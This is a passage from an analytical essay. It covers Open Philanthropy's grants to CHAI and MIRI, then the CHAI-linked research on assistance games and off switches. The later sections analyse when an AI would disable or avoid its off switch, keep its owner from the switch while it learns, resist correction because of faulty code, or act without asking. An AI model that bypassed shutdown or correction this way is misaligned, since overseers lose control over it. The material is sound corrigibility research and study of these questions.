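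Open Philanthropy gave three field-building reasons for funding the center. It said the center would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, discuss it and perhaps make a career of it. The center would also let researchers already working on the subject give it more time and do better work. Finally, Open Philanthropy hoped that a well-funded center at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. It recorded this aim of making AI safety part of academic computer science before there were any results.

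Open Philanthropy had weaker evidence that the plan would work. It had the impression, from an investigation of field-building it had not yet finished, that new academic centers are a very common part of philanthropists' successful efforts to build new fields. But successes alone cannot show whether centers help, because donors who failed to build a field may have founded centers just as often.

Open Philanthropy's remaining reasons for the grant concerned Russell himself. It thought he was more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of comparable seniority it knew of, and it considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation throughout the field.

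Russell estimated that a fully funded center could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant came to $1.11 million a year, enough for 56% to 74% of the first year's budget but only 16% of the later one. Russell also had funding for himself and his students: about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, which had run a grants program for such research in 2015; $280,000 from DARPA, the US military's research agency; and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation. Most of this money was already committed or soon would be.

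Open Philanthropy understood that Russell would not announce a center without substantial new funding, and it knew of no other donor likely to provide much soon. This is the strongest evidence in the grant records that the grant led to the center's founding, because it concerns what would have happened without the grant. If this is right, there would have been no center in August 2016 without the grant. It is harder to say whether there would have been one a year or two later. Russell had applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, in a program that Open Philanthropy considered very competitive. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result, which it expected well into 2017 at the earliest. Its account may also be biased, because a funder explaining a grant has an incentive to believe that the grant was necessary.

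### Did the forecast come true?

Along with its decision, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the center would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of Open Philanthropy's relevant technical advisors would consider it to have a reasonably good reputation in the field. The write-up does not give the outcome, so readers have to infer it.

The center grew slowly at first. It held its first annual workshop in May 2017, and Rosie Campbell arrived as assistant director that October, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. But at the end of 2018 an outside reviewer who had seen detailed accounts from CHAI estimated its 2019 budget at around $3 million. That figure is for planned spending in 2019, while the forecast was about August 2018. Still, CHAI had more likely than not reached $2 million a year by that August, because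 otherwise it would have been planning to increase its spending by more than half.

The evidence about reputation comes partly from Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. Its *Center for Human-Compatible AI* says the center's faculty have a very strong reputation in the field. However, Founders Pledge relied heavily on the judgment of Open Philanthropy's current and former staff, and disclosed that Open Philanthropy had made it several unrelated grants. This circularity would be a serious problem if the question were what AI researchers in general thought of CHAI. But the forecast was only about the opinion of someone Open Philanthropy already consulted, and its staff's views are decent evidence of that opinion.

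So the forecast probably came true, but it was an easy test, because a center can spend $2 million a year and impress one advisor without persuading anyone outside its own circle.

### The review of MIRI

In the same month, Open Philanthropy recommended a much smaller grant of $500,000 to MIRI and explained that decision at far greater length. It had found MIRI's work especially hard to evaluate because the work often fell outside established academic subfields and few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

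MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. At Open Philanthropy's request, it favored work by newer staff, partly so that the reviewers could judge what one more hire would add. Four of the five dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to check. For example, the trillionth digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it can reasonably assign a probability of one in ten to its being a 7. The fifth was about systems that reason reliably about computations like their own, which is close to the problem behind the Löbian obstacle.

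Open Philanthropy's four technical advisors were Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers MIRI had written up. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student were external reviewers. None of the eight saw the fifth result, on "logical induction," because MIRI had only presented it in person and wanted to keep it confidential for the time being. Daniel Dewey, formerly of MIRI and by then a program officer at Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Then the staff and advisors met for a day.

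They concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on Agent Foundations, its program of mathematical research on idealized agents, and, more tentatively, that the program had little potential to reduce the risk compared with other research they might fund. The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." Open Philanthropy judged the total to be about what one might expect from an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student in one to three years. The one clear exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar on theorem-proving software, which its reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced. The advisors also agreed strongly that the program was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years.

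There are reasons to be cautious about this verdict. MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much more discussion than they had time for, whether or not it had made real progress. That is a fair warning about unfamiliar mathematics, but the same argument could excuse weak work. The preference for newer staff may have kept some of MIRI's better papers out of the sample. Christiano, who had thought about these topics longest, tended to be the most optimistic advisor. His optimism could reflect better understanding or, since he had collaborated with MIRI, sympathy. Open Philanthropy leaned toward the first explanation.

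Open Philanthropy could have given MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It thought any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year was defensible, and chose the one that would best signal its attitude. The size of the grant therefore reflects the message Open Philanthropy wanted to send as well as what MIRI needed.

MIRI's earlier work was one of Open Philanthropy's reasons for funding it at all. Open Philanthropy knew that MIRI had written publicly and in depth about value alignment as early as 2001, when very few others paid the problem much attention. Its advisors and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for this. Open Philanthropy had just given Russell's center more than ten times as much, and was thus also crediting MIRI with an important part in making the problem known and stating it sharply.

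Open Philanthropy also thought that MIRI often communicated in "relatively idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways." It believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment, or reluctant to do technical work on the risks for fear of being associated with MIRI. It gave no names or numbers that would let readers check this, but it had talked with people on both sides for years and had little to gain from criticizing a group it was funding. Together with its praise of Russell's reputation, this criticism suggests that the center was meant to present the problem through a respected colleague, from whom researchers might accept it after brushing it aside when MIRI raised it.

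### What the 11-to-1 ratio compared

Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to CHAI was 11.1 times the size of its grant to MIRI that year. This is not evidence that Russell's version of the problem had done better in a technical contest, because Open Philanthropy never weighed his research against MIRI's. In CHAI's case, it described several conversations with Russell, a decision to make AI risk a major priority for 2016, and then more concrete talks about a center. It mentioned no review of papers by Russell or his colleagues. MIRI had to defend its results, while CHAI was funded because of Russell's standing and what the center might do for the field. This difference is defensible, since a center that doesn't exist yet has no results to review.

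The two grants also covered different periods. CHAI's was for five years, while Open Philanthropy thought of MIRI's as $500,000 a year, with a strong chance of renewal. Per year, CHAI's grant was 2.2 times the size of MIRI's.

### The reversal of 2017

CHAI's lead over MIRI in annual funding ended in October 2017, when Open Philanthropy recommended $3,750,000 over three years for MIRI. That was $1.25 million a year, slightly more than CHAI's original grant provided. Open Philanthropy now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget.

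The main reason was a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, the result that no external reviewer had seen in 2016. Logical induction is a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The probabilities are like prices in a market for bets on theorems. A good method sets the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. For example, a trader who spots a pattern in the digits of pi should not be able to keep profiting from it forever, because the prices will come to reflect the pattern too.

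The reviewer was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety, whom others in the field generally regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It said it was still skeptical, given the balance of its advisors' opinions, but it now thought there was a much stronger case that the research had some chance of being extremely valuable. It had also made several more grants in the area, so a large one to MIRI would look less like a special endorsement.

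One favorable review is weak evidence against the earlier panel's judgment, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it would not generally make such a grant to a lab on that basis alone. It also considered its original reasons for supporting MIRI, such as MIRI's distinctive perspectives and history of work on the problem. Still, the reversal shows that in a field this small, one well-placed person's opinion could affect millions of dollars in funding.

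### Later grants to both organizations

Much of CHAI's later support went through BERI, because Open Philanthropy believed that universities often find it hard to spend money flexibly. The first such grant, made in July 2017 according to Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Core Support and CHAI Collaboration*, was for contractors and part-time staff, and helped pay BERI's own core staff. A professor who wants a web developer for two months can get one much faster through BERI than through a university's personnel office.

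Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, records in *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI ML Engineers* that BERI next received money to hire machine learning engineers for its work with CHAI. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy extended this support for machine learning researchers and for CHAI, and CHAI received a smaller sum for graduate students and postdocs, which Good Ventures lists in *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2019)*. Open Philanthropy paid for a computing cluster in February 2022 and then gave $500,000 for CHAI's interns. The internship grant had grown to $1,050,000 by May 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, a copy of the grants database.

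The largest grant renewed CHAI's core funding for five years. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* dates it to January 2021. Open Philanthropy wanted CHAI to expand its research and its training of students. It changed the amount in April 2024 and now lists $11,955,246. The change probably added about $600,000, since EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* put Open Philanthropy's total support for CHAI at just over $17.1 million in June 2022, and the three direct grants now add up to $17.7 million.

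Open Philanthropy supplemented MIRI's 2017 grant in February 2019 and increased the supplement that November. In 2020 it gave MIRI $7,703,750, which MIRI (2020) called its largest grant to date. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists only $6,243,750, dated February 2020. Open Philanthropy had expected the difference to come from a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. It later dropped the partnership, and other funders made up the amount.

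The table lists the grants in order. The last column shows the total granted for CHAI up to each grant's date, including money through BERI, divided by the total granted to MIRI. Amounts that Open Philanthropy later revised appear at their final value under the original date.

| Date | For CHAI | For MIRI | Running ratio, CHAI to MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $5,555,550 | $500,000 | 11.1 |
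| July 2017 | $403,890 (BERI) | | 11.9 |
| October 2017 | | $3,750,000 | 1.40 |
| January 2019 | $250,000 (BERI) | | 1.46 |
| February 2019 | | $2,652,500 | 0.90 |
| November 2019 | $200,000 and $705,000 (BERI) | | 1.03 |
| February 2020 | | $7,703,750 | 0.49 |
| January 2021 | $11,955,246 | | 1.31 |
| February 2022 | $1,126,160 (BERI) | | 1.38 |
| After February 2022 | $1,050,000 (BERI) | | 1.45 |

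The totals of $21.2 million for CHAI and $14.6 million for MIRI leave out a few small items. Longterm Wiki's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — AI Safety Retraining Program* lists another $150,000 for MIRI to help programmers move into AI safety. Including it would lower the final ratio to 1.44. Open Philanthropy also gave BERI $150,000 in general support and $100,000 in a later grant, neither of them reserved for CHAI. Longterm Wiki's *Press Shop — Support for Human Compatible* lists $17,000 for a firm that publicized Russell's 2019 book, so Open Philanthropy helped pay for Russell's public advocacy as well as the center's research.

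The five years of the 2021 renewal ended in January 2026, and direct grants to CHAI appear to stop there. Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* records that the same funder, Open Philanthropy, recommended $775,000 for Anca Dragan's Berkeley laboratory in February 2025. Dragan was one of CHAI's founding investigators, but this gift was to her own lab, not to the center.

### Reading the ratio over time

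Open Philanthropy's 2016 grants favored CHAI, an academic center, over MIRI, a nonprofit, but by February 2020 it had given MIRI about twice as much as CHAI in total. Including the rest of the 2019 grant, MIRI expected $4.38 million a year from Open Philanthropy in 2020 and 2021, about 60% of its predicted budget. CHAI moved ahead again only when its grant was renewed in 2021.

Open Philanthropy's larger grants to MIRI reflected a change in how it set the amount, not a better opinion of MIRI's research. In 2016 it had warned that it was unlikely to keep renewing its support after two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the work was valuable. In 2019 and 2020 it wrote that it saw the basic pros and cons much as it had in its earlier write-ups, but it now based the amount on the combined judgments of a committee for supporting effective altruism, the movement that tries to work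 out how to do the most good with limited resources. Open Philanthropy had described MIRI as part of that community in 2016.

MIRI's funding also supported less and less academic work. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most new results private unless it specifically decided to release them, so its largest grant came after it had mostly stopped publishing. Funding alone does not seem to explain how value alignment became an academic subject, because MIRI received $14.6 million and much of it paid for research that academics could not read. CHAI's money went to doctoral students, postdocs and interns at a university, who had strong reasons to publish.

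### What the dates and amounts leave open

CHAI grew while it had this funding. In its message to donors on the Founders Pledge website, the center listed 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, around 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of 5. Its workshop had 85 attendees in May 2019 and 150 in 2020, when it was held online. Founders Pledge argued that CHAI was especially valuable for giving a controversial subject academic legitimacy.

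These numbers are about the best evidence of an effect that grant records can provide, but they don't establish one. Some of the doctoral students might have worked on the same problems at Berkeley without a center, since Russell, Abbeel and Dragan were there anyway. Others might have gone into computer vision instead. To tell the difference, one would need to know what the students planned to do before they arrived, or compare them with similar students at a university without such a center, and a list of amounts and dates doesn't provide either kind of information.

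However, the dates do rule out some claims. The grant cannot have paid for the idea of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the first version of the assistance game, because the paper was already public on 9 June 2016, eleven weeks before CHAI's launch. Founders Pledge named it as one of CHAI's potentially most significant achievements, and the credit has some basis, since several of its authors became CHAI investigators and researchers. Russell's comments on Edge and the research agenda he wrote with Dewey and Tegmark also came before the grant. By the time Open Philanthropy funded the center, Russell had already restated the problem in academic terms, and the money could at most help other people take it up.

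Open Philanthropy had given over $110 million to work on AI risk by early 2019, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected*. Half of that went to one new policy center at Georgetown University. The grants for CHAI up to that point came to $6.2 million, or about 6%. If Open Philanthropy's spending did change how computer scientists thought, these totals don't show how much of the change was due to CHAI.

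### One network of donors

By June 2022, according to the EA Forum, CHAI had received $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and a little more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy gave about 95% of the combined total. The three funders are not fully independent of one another, since all have close ties to effective altruism.

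The same people also held several roles. Dewey co-wrote Russell's research agenda and later, as a program officer, handled grants for BERI's work with CHAI. Critch worked for MIRI, founded BERI and became a researcher at CHAI. BERI received Open Philanthropy's money for CHAI and separately gave MIRI $300,000 in 2020. None of this was secret, and some overlap is hard to avoid in a field with so few people. But it means a grant, a favorable evaluation and a recommendation to other donors may all come from the same small group.

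Ahmed and colleagues made a broader version of this criticism in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and the long-term future had merged into one "epistemic community," a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They wrote that the community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research and prize competitions, and that large donations help it expand. For example, a student may first encounter the community's concerns in a campus reading group, take career advice from the community and then do research that it counts as evidence for those concerns. Ahmed and colleagues wanted outsiders to understand this culture before accepting its claims about the harms of AI. They also noted that others often portray the community as opposed to researchers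 who work on the harms that AI systems already cause.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* extends their description to much of today's research and policymaking. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* makes a different complaint. It describes how researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and suggests that they got rid of academia's baggage but perhaps also lost some of its strengths.

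These criticisms apply only partly to CHAI. Its founders were professors with established careers, and its students had to satisfy a university and the reviewers at ordinary conferences, which partly answers the complaint about insularity. It is a weaker answer to Ahmed and colleagues, who include academic research groups among those that attract the donations. Their example of a sudden infusion of money is the FTX Future Fund, which the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried backed in 2022, six years after CHAI opened. Their argument is about how a community sustains itself, and showing that donors changed what CHAI's researchers concluded would require separate evidence.

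There is also a case for the donors. Open Philanthropy published a harsh assessment of MIRI even though it considered MIRI particularly well aligned with its own values. A network that only looked after its friends would probably not have done that, though the much larger grants that followed weaken the point. Open Philanthropy also said openly that it was trying to build a field, and it claimed that nobody else would fund the center soon. If that was true, the practical alternative to one dominant donor was a smaller effort or none.

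Russell had published his position before the grant, so donors did not create it. But they can still be criticized for their influence on which problem got a center. Many professors think their field neglects some problem, and in 2016 a single funder's priorities helped decide that Russell's would get one.

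## What the center's researchers proved and tested

The center's research started from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a paper older than the center. It turned Russell's idea of a machine that learns what people want into a game with exact rules. Its lead author, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, was a doctoral student of Dragan, Abbeel and Russell. He later discussed the paper on the podcast AXRP (2021), along with two that followed it, on off switches and on badly chosen rewards. The three papers made definite claims that other researchers could attack, and several soon did.

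### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person a robot watches acts as efficiently as if she were alone. But someone who makes coffee efficiently teaches the robot poorly, because she never shows it where the spare coffee is or what to do when the pot has sat on the hot plate too long, and the robot never gets to ask what a button does.

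They therefore made the person and the robot two players on the same side. An assistance game, which they called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has these parts:

- $S$ is the set of states the world can be in.
- $A^H$ and $A^R$ are the actions open to the human and to the robot.
- $T(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)$ gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and what both players do.
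- $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$ is the reward, which is the same for both players. The parameter $\theta$, from a set $\Theta$, describes what the person wants.
- $P_0(s_0, \theta)$ is the prior, the probability of each starting state and each possible $\theta$.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor.

Both players know all of this at the start. Then chance picks a starting state and a value of $\theta$, and only the person sees $\theta$. At each step both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. The best pair of policies is the one that maximizes

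$$E\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right].$$

The person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, though the rules require neither. The robot earns more reward for both of them once it has a better idea of $\theta$.

Games in which several players hold private information are usually impractical to solve exactly because the known methods take doubly exponential time. In an assistance game, the only private information is the person's knowledge of $\theta$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this to prove that the game reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, and that the best policies need to depend only on the current state and the robot's probabilities for $\theta$. They acknowledged that even the reduced problem is hard to solve.

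### Why an expert makes a poor teacher

Their main result is that showing a robot expert behavior is not always the person's best move. They prove this with an example in which a person values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1 - \theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. She makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

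Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she likes staples slightly more. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each would be worth only 1. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below one half, uses the average, 0.25, and makes 90 staples. These are worth 45.9 to her, for a total of 46.92.

If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02. The robot now concludes that she hardly cares which she gets and makes 50 of each, worth 50, for a total of 51. Below one half, the two strategies pay the same when

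$$1 + 50 = 2(1-\theta) + 90(1-\theta), \quad \text{or} \quad \theta = \tfrac{41}{92} \approx 0.45.$$

By symmetry, she should make one of each when $\theta$ is between 41/92 and 51/92, while the expert does so only when $\theta$ is exactly 1/2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved only that such games exist, and in this one teaching raises the expected total only slightly, from 69 to about 69.3 over all values of $\theta$. They still drew the lesson that designers shouldn't assume a demonstration is the best way to do the task, because people who know how a robot learns will give it demonstrations that are good for learning.

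The researchers tested the size of the effect on a grid where the reward was a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features. During the first half of each game, a simulated person steered while the robot watched. Then the robot started from a random square and acted alone. They drew 500 sets of weights and ran each with a simulated expert and with a simulated teacher, a program that gave up some reward to make the weights easier to infer. In one illustrated example, the expert went straight to the most valuable area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, while the teacher visited both valuable areas. The teacher did better on all three measures, including how much reward the robot lost by not knowing the true weights. In a second test, the researchers found that the robot should expect the person to be good at the task but not perfect.

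No people took part in the tests. The teaching program was built around the robot's method of inference, which a real person would have to guess. The tests therefore show how much good teaching could help, but not whether people teach this way.

A reviewer for NIPS, which accepted the paper, summarized it as a model for "learning from demonstration problems" that was practical for small cases (NIPS, 2016). Learning from demonstration is a routine subject in robotics, and the reviewer could judge the paper without any opinion about superhuman AI, unlike most of what MIRI had written.

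### The off switch

Russell had also proposed that a robot unsure of what people want would let them switch it off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when this is true. The problem came partly from MIRI. In 2015, Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky had posed a "shutdown problem" and tried to adjust a given utility function so that a machine would accept shutdown. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of that work was a machine indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The 2016 paper's acknowledgments list support from both the center and Open Philanthropy.

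In the game, a robot is considering an action worth $U$ to a person. She knows $U$, and the robot has only probabilities for it. It has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the switch, which pays $E[U]$ on average.
- It can switch itself off, which pays 0.
- It can announce the action and wait. A rational person lets it go ahead if $U$ is positive and switches it off otherwise, so waiting pays $E[\max(U, 0)]$.

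Whatever $U$ turns out to be, $\max(U,0)$ is at least as large as $U$ and at least as large as 0. The same must hold for the averages:

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\geq\; \max\left(E[U],\, 0\right).$$

Waiting is therefore never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better if $U$ might be positive and might be negative.

Suppose a household robot plans to throw out a pile of old papers. With probability 0.7 they are junk, and clearing them is worth 40 to the owner. With probability 0.3 they include something she needs, and throwing them out has a value of −60 to her. The expected value of acting at once is $0.7 \times 40 - 0.3 \times 60 = 10$. If the robot asks first, she stops it in the bad case, so the expected value rises to $0.7 \times 40 = 28$. The difference of 18 is the expected loss that her veto prevents.

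Now let her make the wrong decision with probability $e$, whichever case she is in. Waiting then pays

$$28(1-e) - 18e = 28 - 46e,$$

which falls to 10 when $e = 18/46$, or about 0.39. The robot should ask an owner who is wrong a third of the time, but not one who is wrong half the time.

A robot that is certain gains nothing by asking its owner. If it is sure the papers are junk, it expects 40 from acting and 40 from asking a rational owner. If she errs one time in ten, it expects only 36 from asking, so it has a reason to bypass her. It has the same reason when it is certain but wrong, which is when people most need the switch.

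Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modeled human error more realistically than a fixed $e$ does. Their "noisily rational" person makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The probability that she allows an action is

$$\pi(U) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-U/\beta)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a less reliable person. If $\beta = 20$, the owner wrongly stops the useful clear-out about 12% of the time but wrongly allows the harmful one only about 5% of the time, and asking pays 23.8. When the robot's uncertainty about $U$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the advantage $\Delta$ of waiting over the better of the other two options is

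$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C),$$

where $C$ is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow $U$. The second is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. Their example of a negative $\Delta$ is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car has little doubt about what it should do, and the toddler's decisions carry almost no information, so the car shouldn't offer her an off switch.

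Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) objected in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* that the original analysis was not fully game-theoretic, because it treated the person as an irrational player and relied on unrealistic bell-curve and noise assumptions. Their objection concerns the results about fallible people. The basic inequality holds for any distribution of $U$.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed why designers should not simply make robots very unsure. In simulations with many possible customers, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but worse at choosing what to propose, and the loss grew with the number of available actions.

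### Incentives and self-modification

The off-switch theorem is a formal proof of the kind Russell had called for at the center's launch, but it depends on the assumptions that the robot's payoff is the same as the person's, that the robot's probabilities are sensible, and that the person decides well enough. MIRI wanted a guarantee that would still hold after a machine had rewritten itself many times. The off-switch game lasts for one decision, and none of the robot's three options is to rewrite itself or build another machine.

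MIRI had explicitly asked for this in 2015, when Soares and colleagues included among their criteria that a machine should create other agents only if those agents also obey shutdown commands. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, the agenda by Soares and Fallenstein, had separate headings for highly reliable agents, error-tolerant agents and the specification of values. The Berkeley papers fit under the last two and hardly touch the first, which covers the Löbian obstacle.

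MIRI's version would have given a stronger guarantee against a change of goals, but it was much harder to achieve. The off-switch inequality can be proved in a few lines, and anyone who doubts an assumption can drop it and check whether the result still holds. Later papers dropped the assumptions of a shared payoff, a single round and free advice, as well as the model of human error. This suited academic computer science well, since each weak assumption could be the subject of a new paper.

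### What happens when the model is wrong

In the off-switch game, the robot may be unsure what the person wants, but it is always right about how to find out. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) asked what happens when the programmers make a mistake. MIRI supported the research.

In his example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The person knows $\theta$ and gives the robot orders. With probability 0.1, a sign error in the code makes the robot calculate $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It then prefers the risky action whatever $\theta$ is, so no order can change its choice. When $\theta = 1$, it expects to gain 54, but the person loses 50. This happens 5% of the time and lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. In the other 95% of cases, the person gains at most 2, which adds at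 most 1.9 to the expected value, so the person would be better off without the robot.

Adding an off switch doesn't help, because the robot wrongly calculates that it would lose by obeying. Carey then supposed that programmers hard-code obedience to the shutdown command. The person can order the safe action and then a shutdown, which yields 1 if the robot is sound and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. Hard-coding fails if the robot can find a route to its goal that avoids the place where the switch works. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when nothing is wrong. If the reward exactly equals what it would lose, the robot will still avoid the switch for any small benefit, such as reusing the switch's parts.

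Carey argued more broadly that a shutdown button is for when every other precaution has failed. He therefore wanted it to depend on one small piece of verified code, whereas the off-switch theorem depends on an entire prior and reward model being right.

A few months earlier, in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) had examined the same question by studying when a robot should disobey. They proved that, with a correct model, the best robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person makes mistakes, a robot that infers her preferences from her orders eventually does better than one that follows the orders literally, and in the long run it obeys an order only when that order is the best one. They wanted a self-driving car to give up control when its owner thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child switches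 on manual mode by accident.

The researchers also tested robots with wrong models of what a person cares about. In simulations with 10 actions and 10 features, a robot obeyed less than it should have when its model left out something the person cared about, and obeyed more when its model included irrelevant features. They therefore recommended rich models. They also proposed an early check for missing features. A robot that assumes the person has whichever preferences make her orders most likely should nearly always obey her first order. If it is about to disobey that order, its model is probably missing something, and it should obey.

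This catches one kind of error, but Carey replied that a system that handles some kinds of error will still resist correction for the others. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) described the disagreement as whether the robot's reliance on its own estimate was "a feature" or "a bug." The two papers disagree less than that suggests, because Milli and colleagues were describing what a robot with a good model should do, and they agreed that, in the meantime, robots with approximate models should err on the side of obedience.

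Later work has strengthened Carey's side. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) considers a class of problems in which the machine can replace its own reward with a large constant. It proves that if the machine simply maximizes expected reward, no single reward function can meet all of the 2015 criteria throughout that class. It proposes using several rewards in strict order of priority, so that the machine considers its task only after it has satisfied the rewards for safety. As in Carey's example, the designer adds obedience separately, and the machine no longer has to work out for itself that it should obey.

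### Fully updated deference

Yudkowsky objected that a machine's uncertainty won't last. The robot in the example asks about the papers because the owner knows something it doesn't. If it could instead lock the study door, read her correspondence until it knew which papers mattered, and then act, it would expect 28. That is the same as it would expect from asking a perfectly reliable owner, and more than the 25.7 from asking one who errs one time in twenty. The robot would therefore have a reason to keep her away from the switch while it found out. Once it had learned all it could, it would have no further reason to defer to her. Yudkowsky and MIRI called this the problem of fully updated deference.

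In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the switch is the robot's only source of information. They had conceded in their conclusion that a robot with other sources might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

If the robot ends up with the right answer, its owner loses only control. The danger is that it settles on a wrong answer that no evidence can correct. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrated this with a machine whose only hypotheses are that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The machine would learn from being shut down that blue was wrong. But it could also ask people their favorite color, hear "red," and fill the universe with red paperclips over their objections.

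Russell replied on the same website that the example depends on a prior that gives zero probability to everything people actually want. A sensible prior starts broad, and a machine with one will ask permission and act cautiously while it learns. If the prior misses the truth only slightly, so that the machine delivers 99.9% of the possible value, people would still probably be far better off than without it. He also questioned the option of staying on to observe, which is safe without permission only if it is certain to be harmless. A machine that uses scarce resources or blocks a railway line is not harmless.

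Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops exploring when it no longer expects further evidence to be worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain, and that it can foresee that point and protect itself in advance. He expected that any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle far from human values. A rule that did work, he added, would produce a machine that never needed correcting, which is different from one that people can correct.

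According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the machine could end up with an uncorrectably wrong model of what people want. The mathematics can't settle that. Yudkowsky seems right that uncertainty alone does not make a machine permanently correctable, and the 2016 paper comes close to saying so. Russell replies that choosing a good prior can make the problem small. Nobody has yet written one down for human values in general, so his optimism is about future research. But a machine that defers for a long time while it learns would be useful if people used that time to check what it had learned.

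### When the machine knows more than the person

In the original game, the person is assumed to know everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removed this assumption. All six authors, including Russell, were at the center.

In their main example, someone wants an AI assistant to delete files. Her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on only one version, equally likely to be either, and only the assistant knows which. The table shows what running the code is worth to both of them. Not running it is worth 0.

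| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she has to decide without knowing what the code is. On version 1.0 the average result is −1, so she says no. On version 2.0 it is +2, so she says yes. The expected payoff over the four equally likely cases is $(-1 + 5)/4 = 1$.

They can do better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code. The older code earns +3 or −1. For the newer code, she says no on version 1.0 and yes on version 2.0, earning 0 or +5. The expected payoff is $(3 - 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4$. Garber and colleagues showed that no other arrangement does as well, so the assistant should sometimes act without asking her, even when she is perfectly rational and they share the same payoff.

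The researchers proved that the assistant can still always defer to the human if she knows everything it knows. But they also found cases in which giving her more information, giving the assistant less, or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages made the assistant defer less.

In these games the assistant avoids the off switch for the person's benefit, and she would agree to this beforehand. That is less alarming than a machine turning against its owner. But the assistant is useful because its model is right, and from the outside she couldn't tell it from one of Carey's faulty robots. The result matters most for very capable systems, which are also the ones likely to know things that people don't.

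### From a grid of lava to Minecraft

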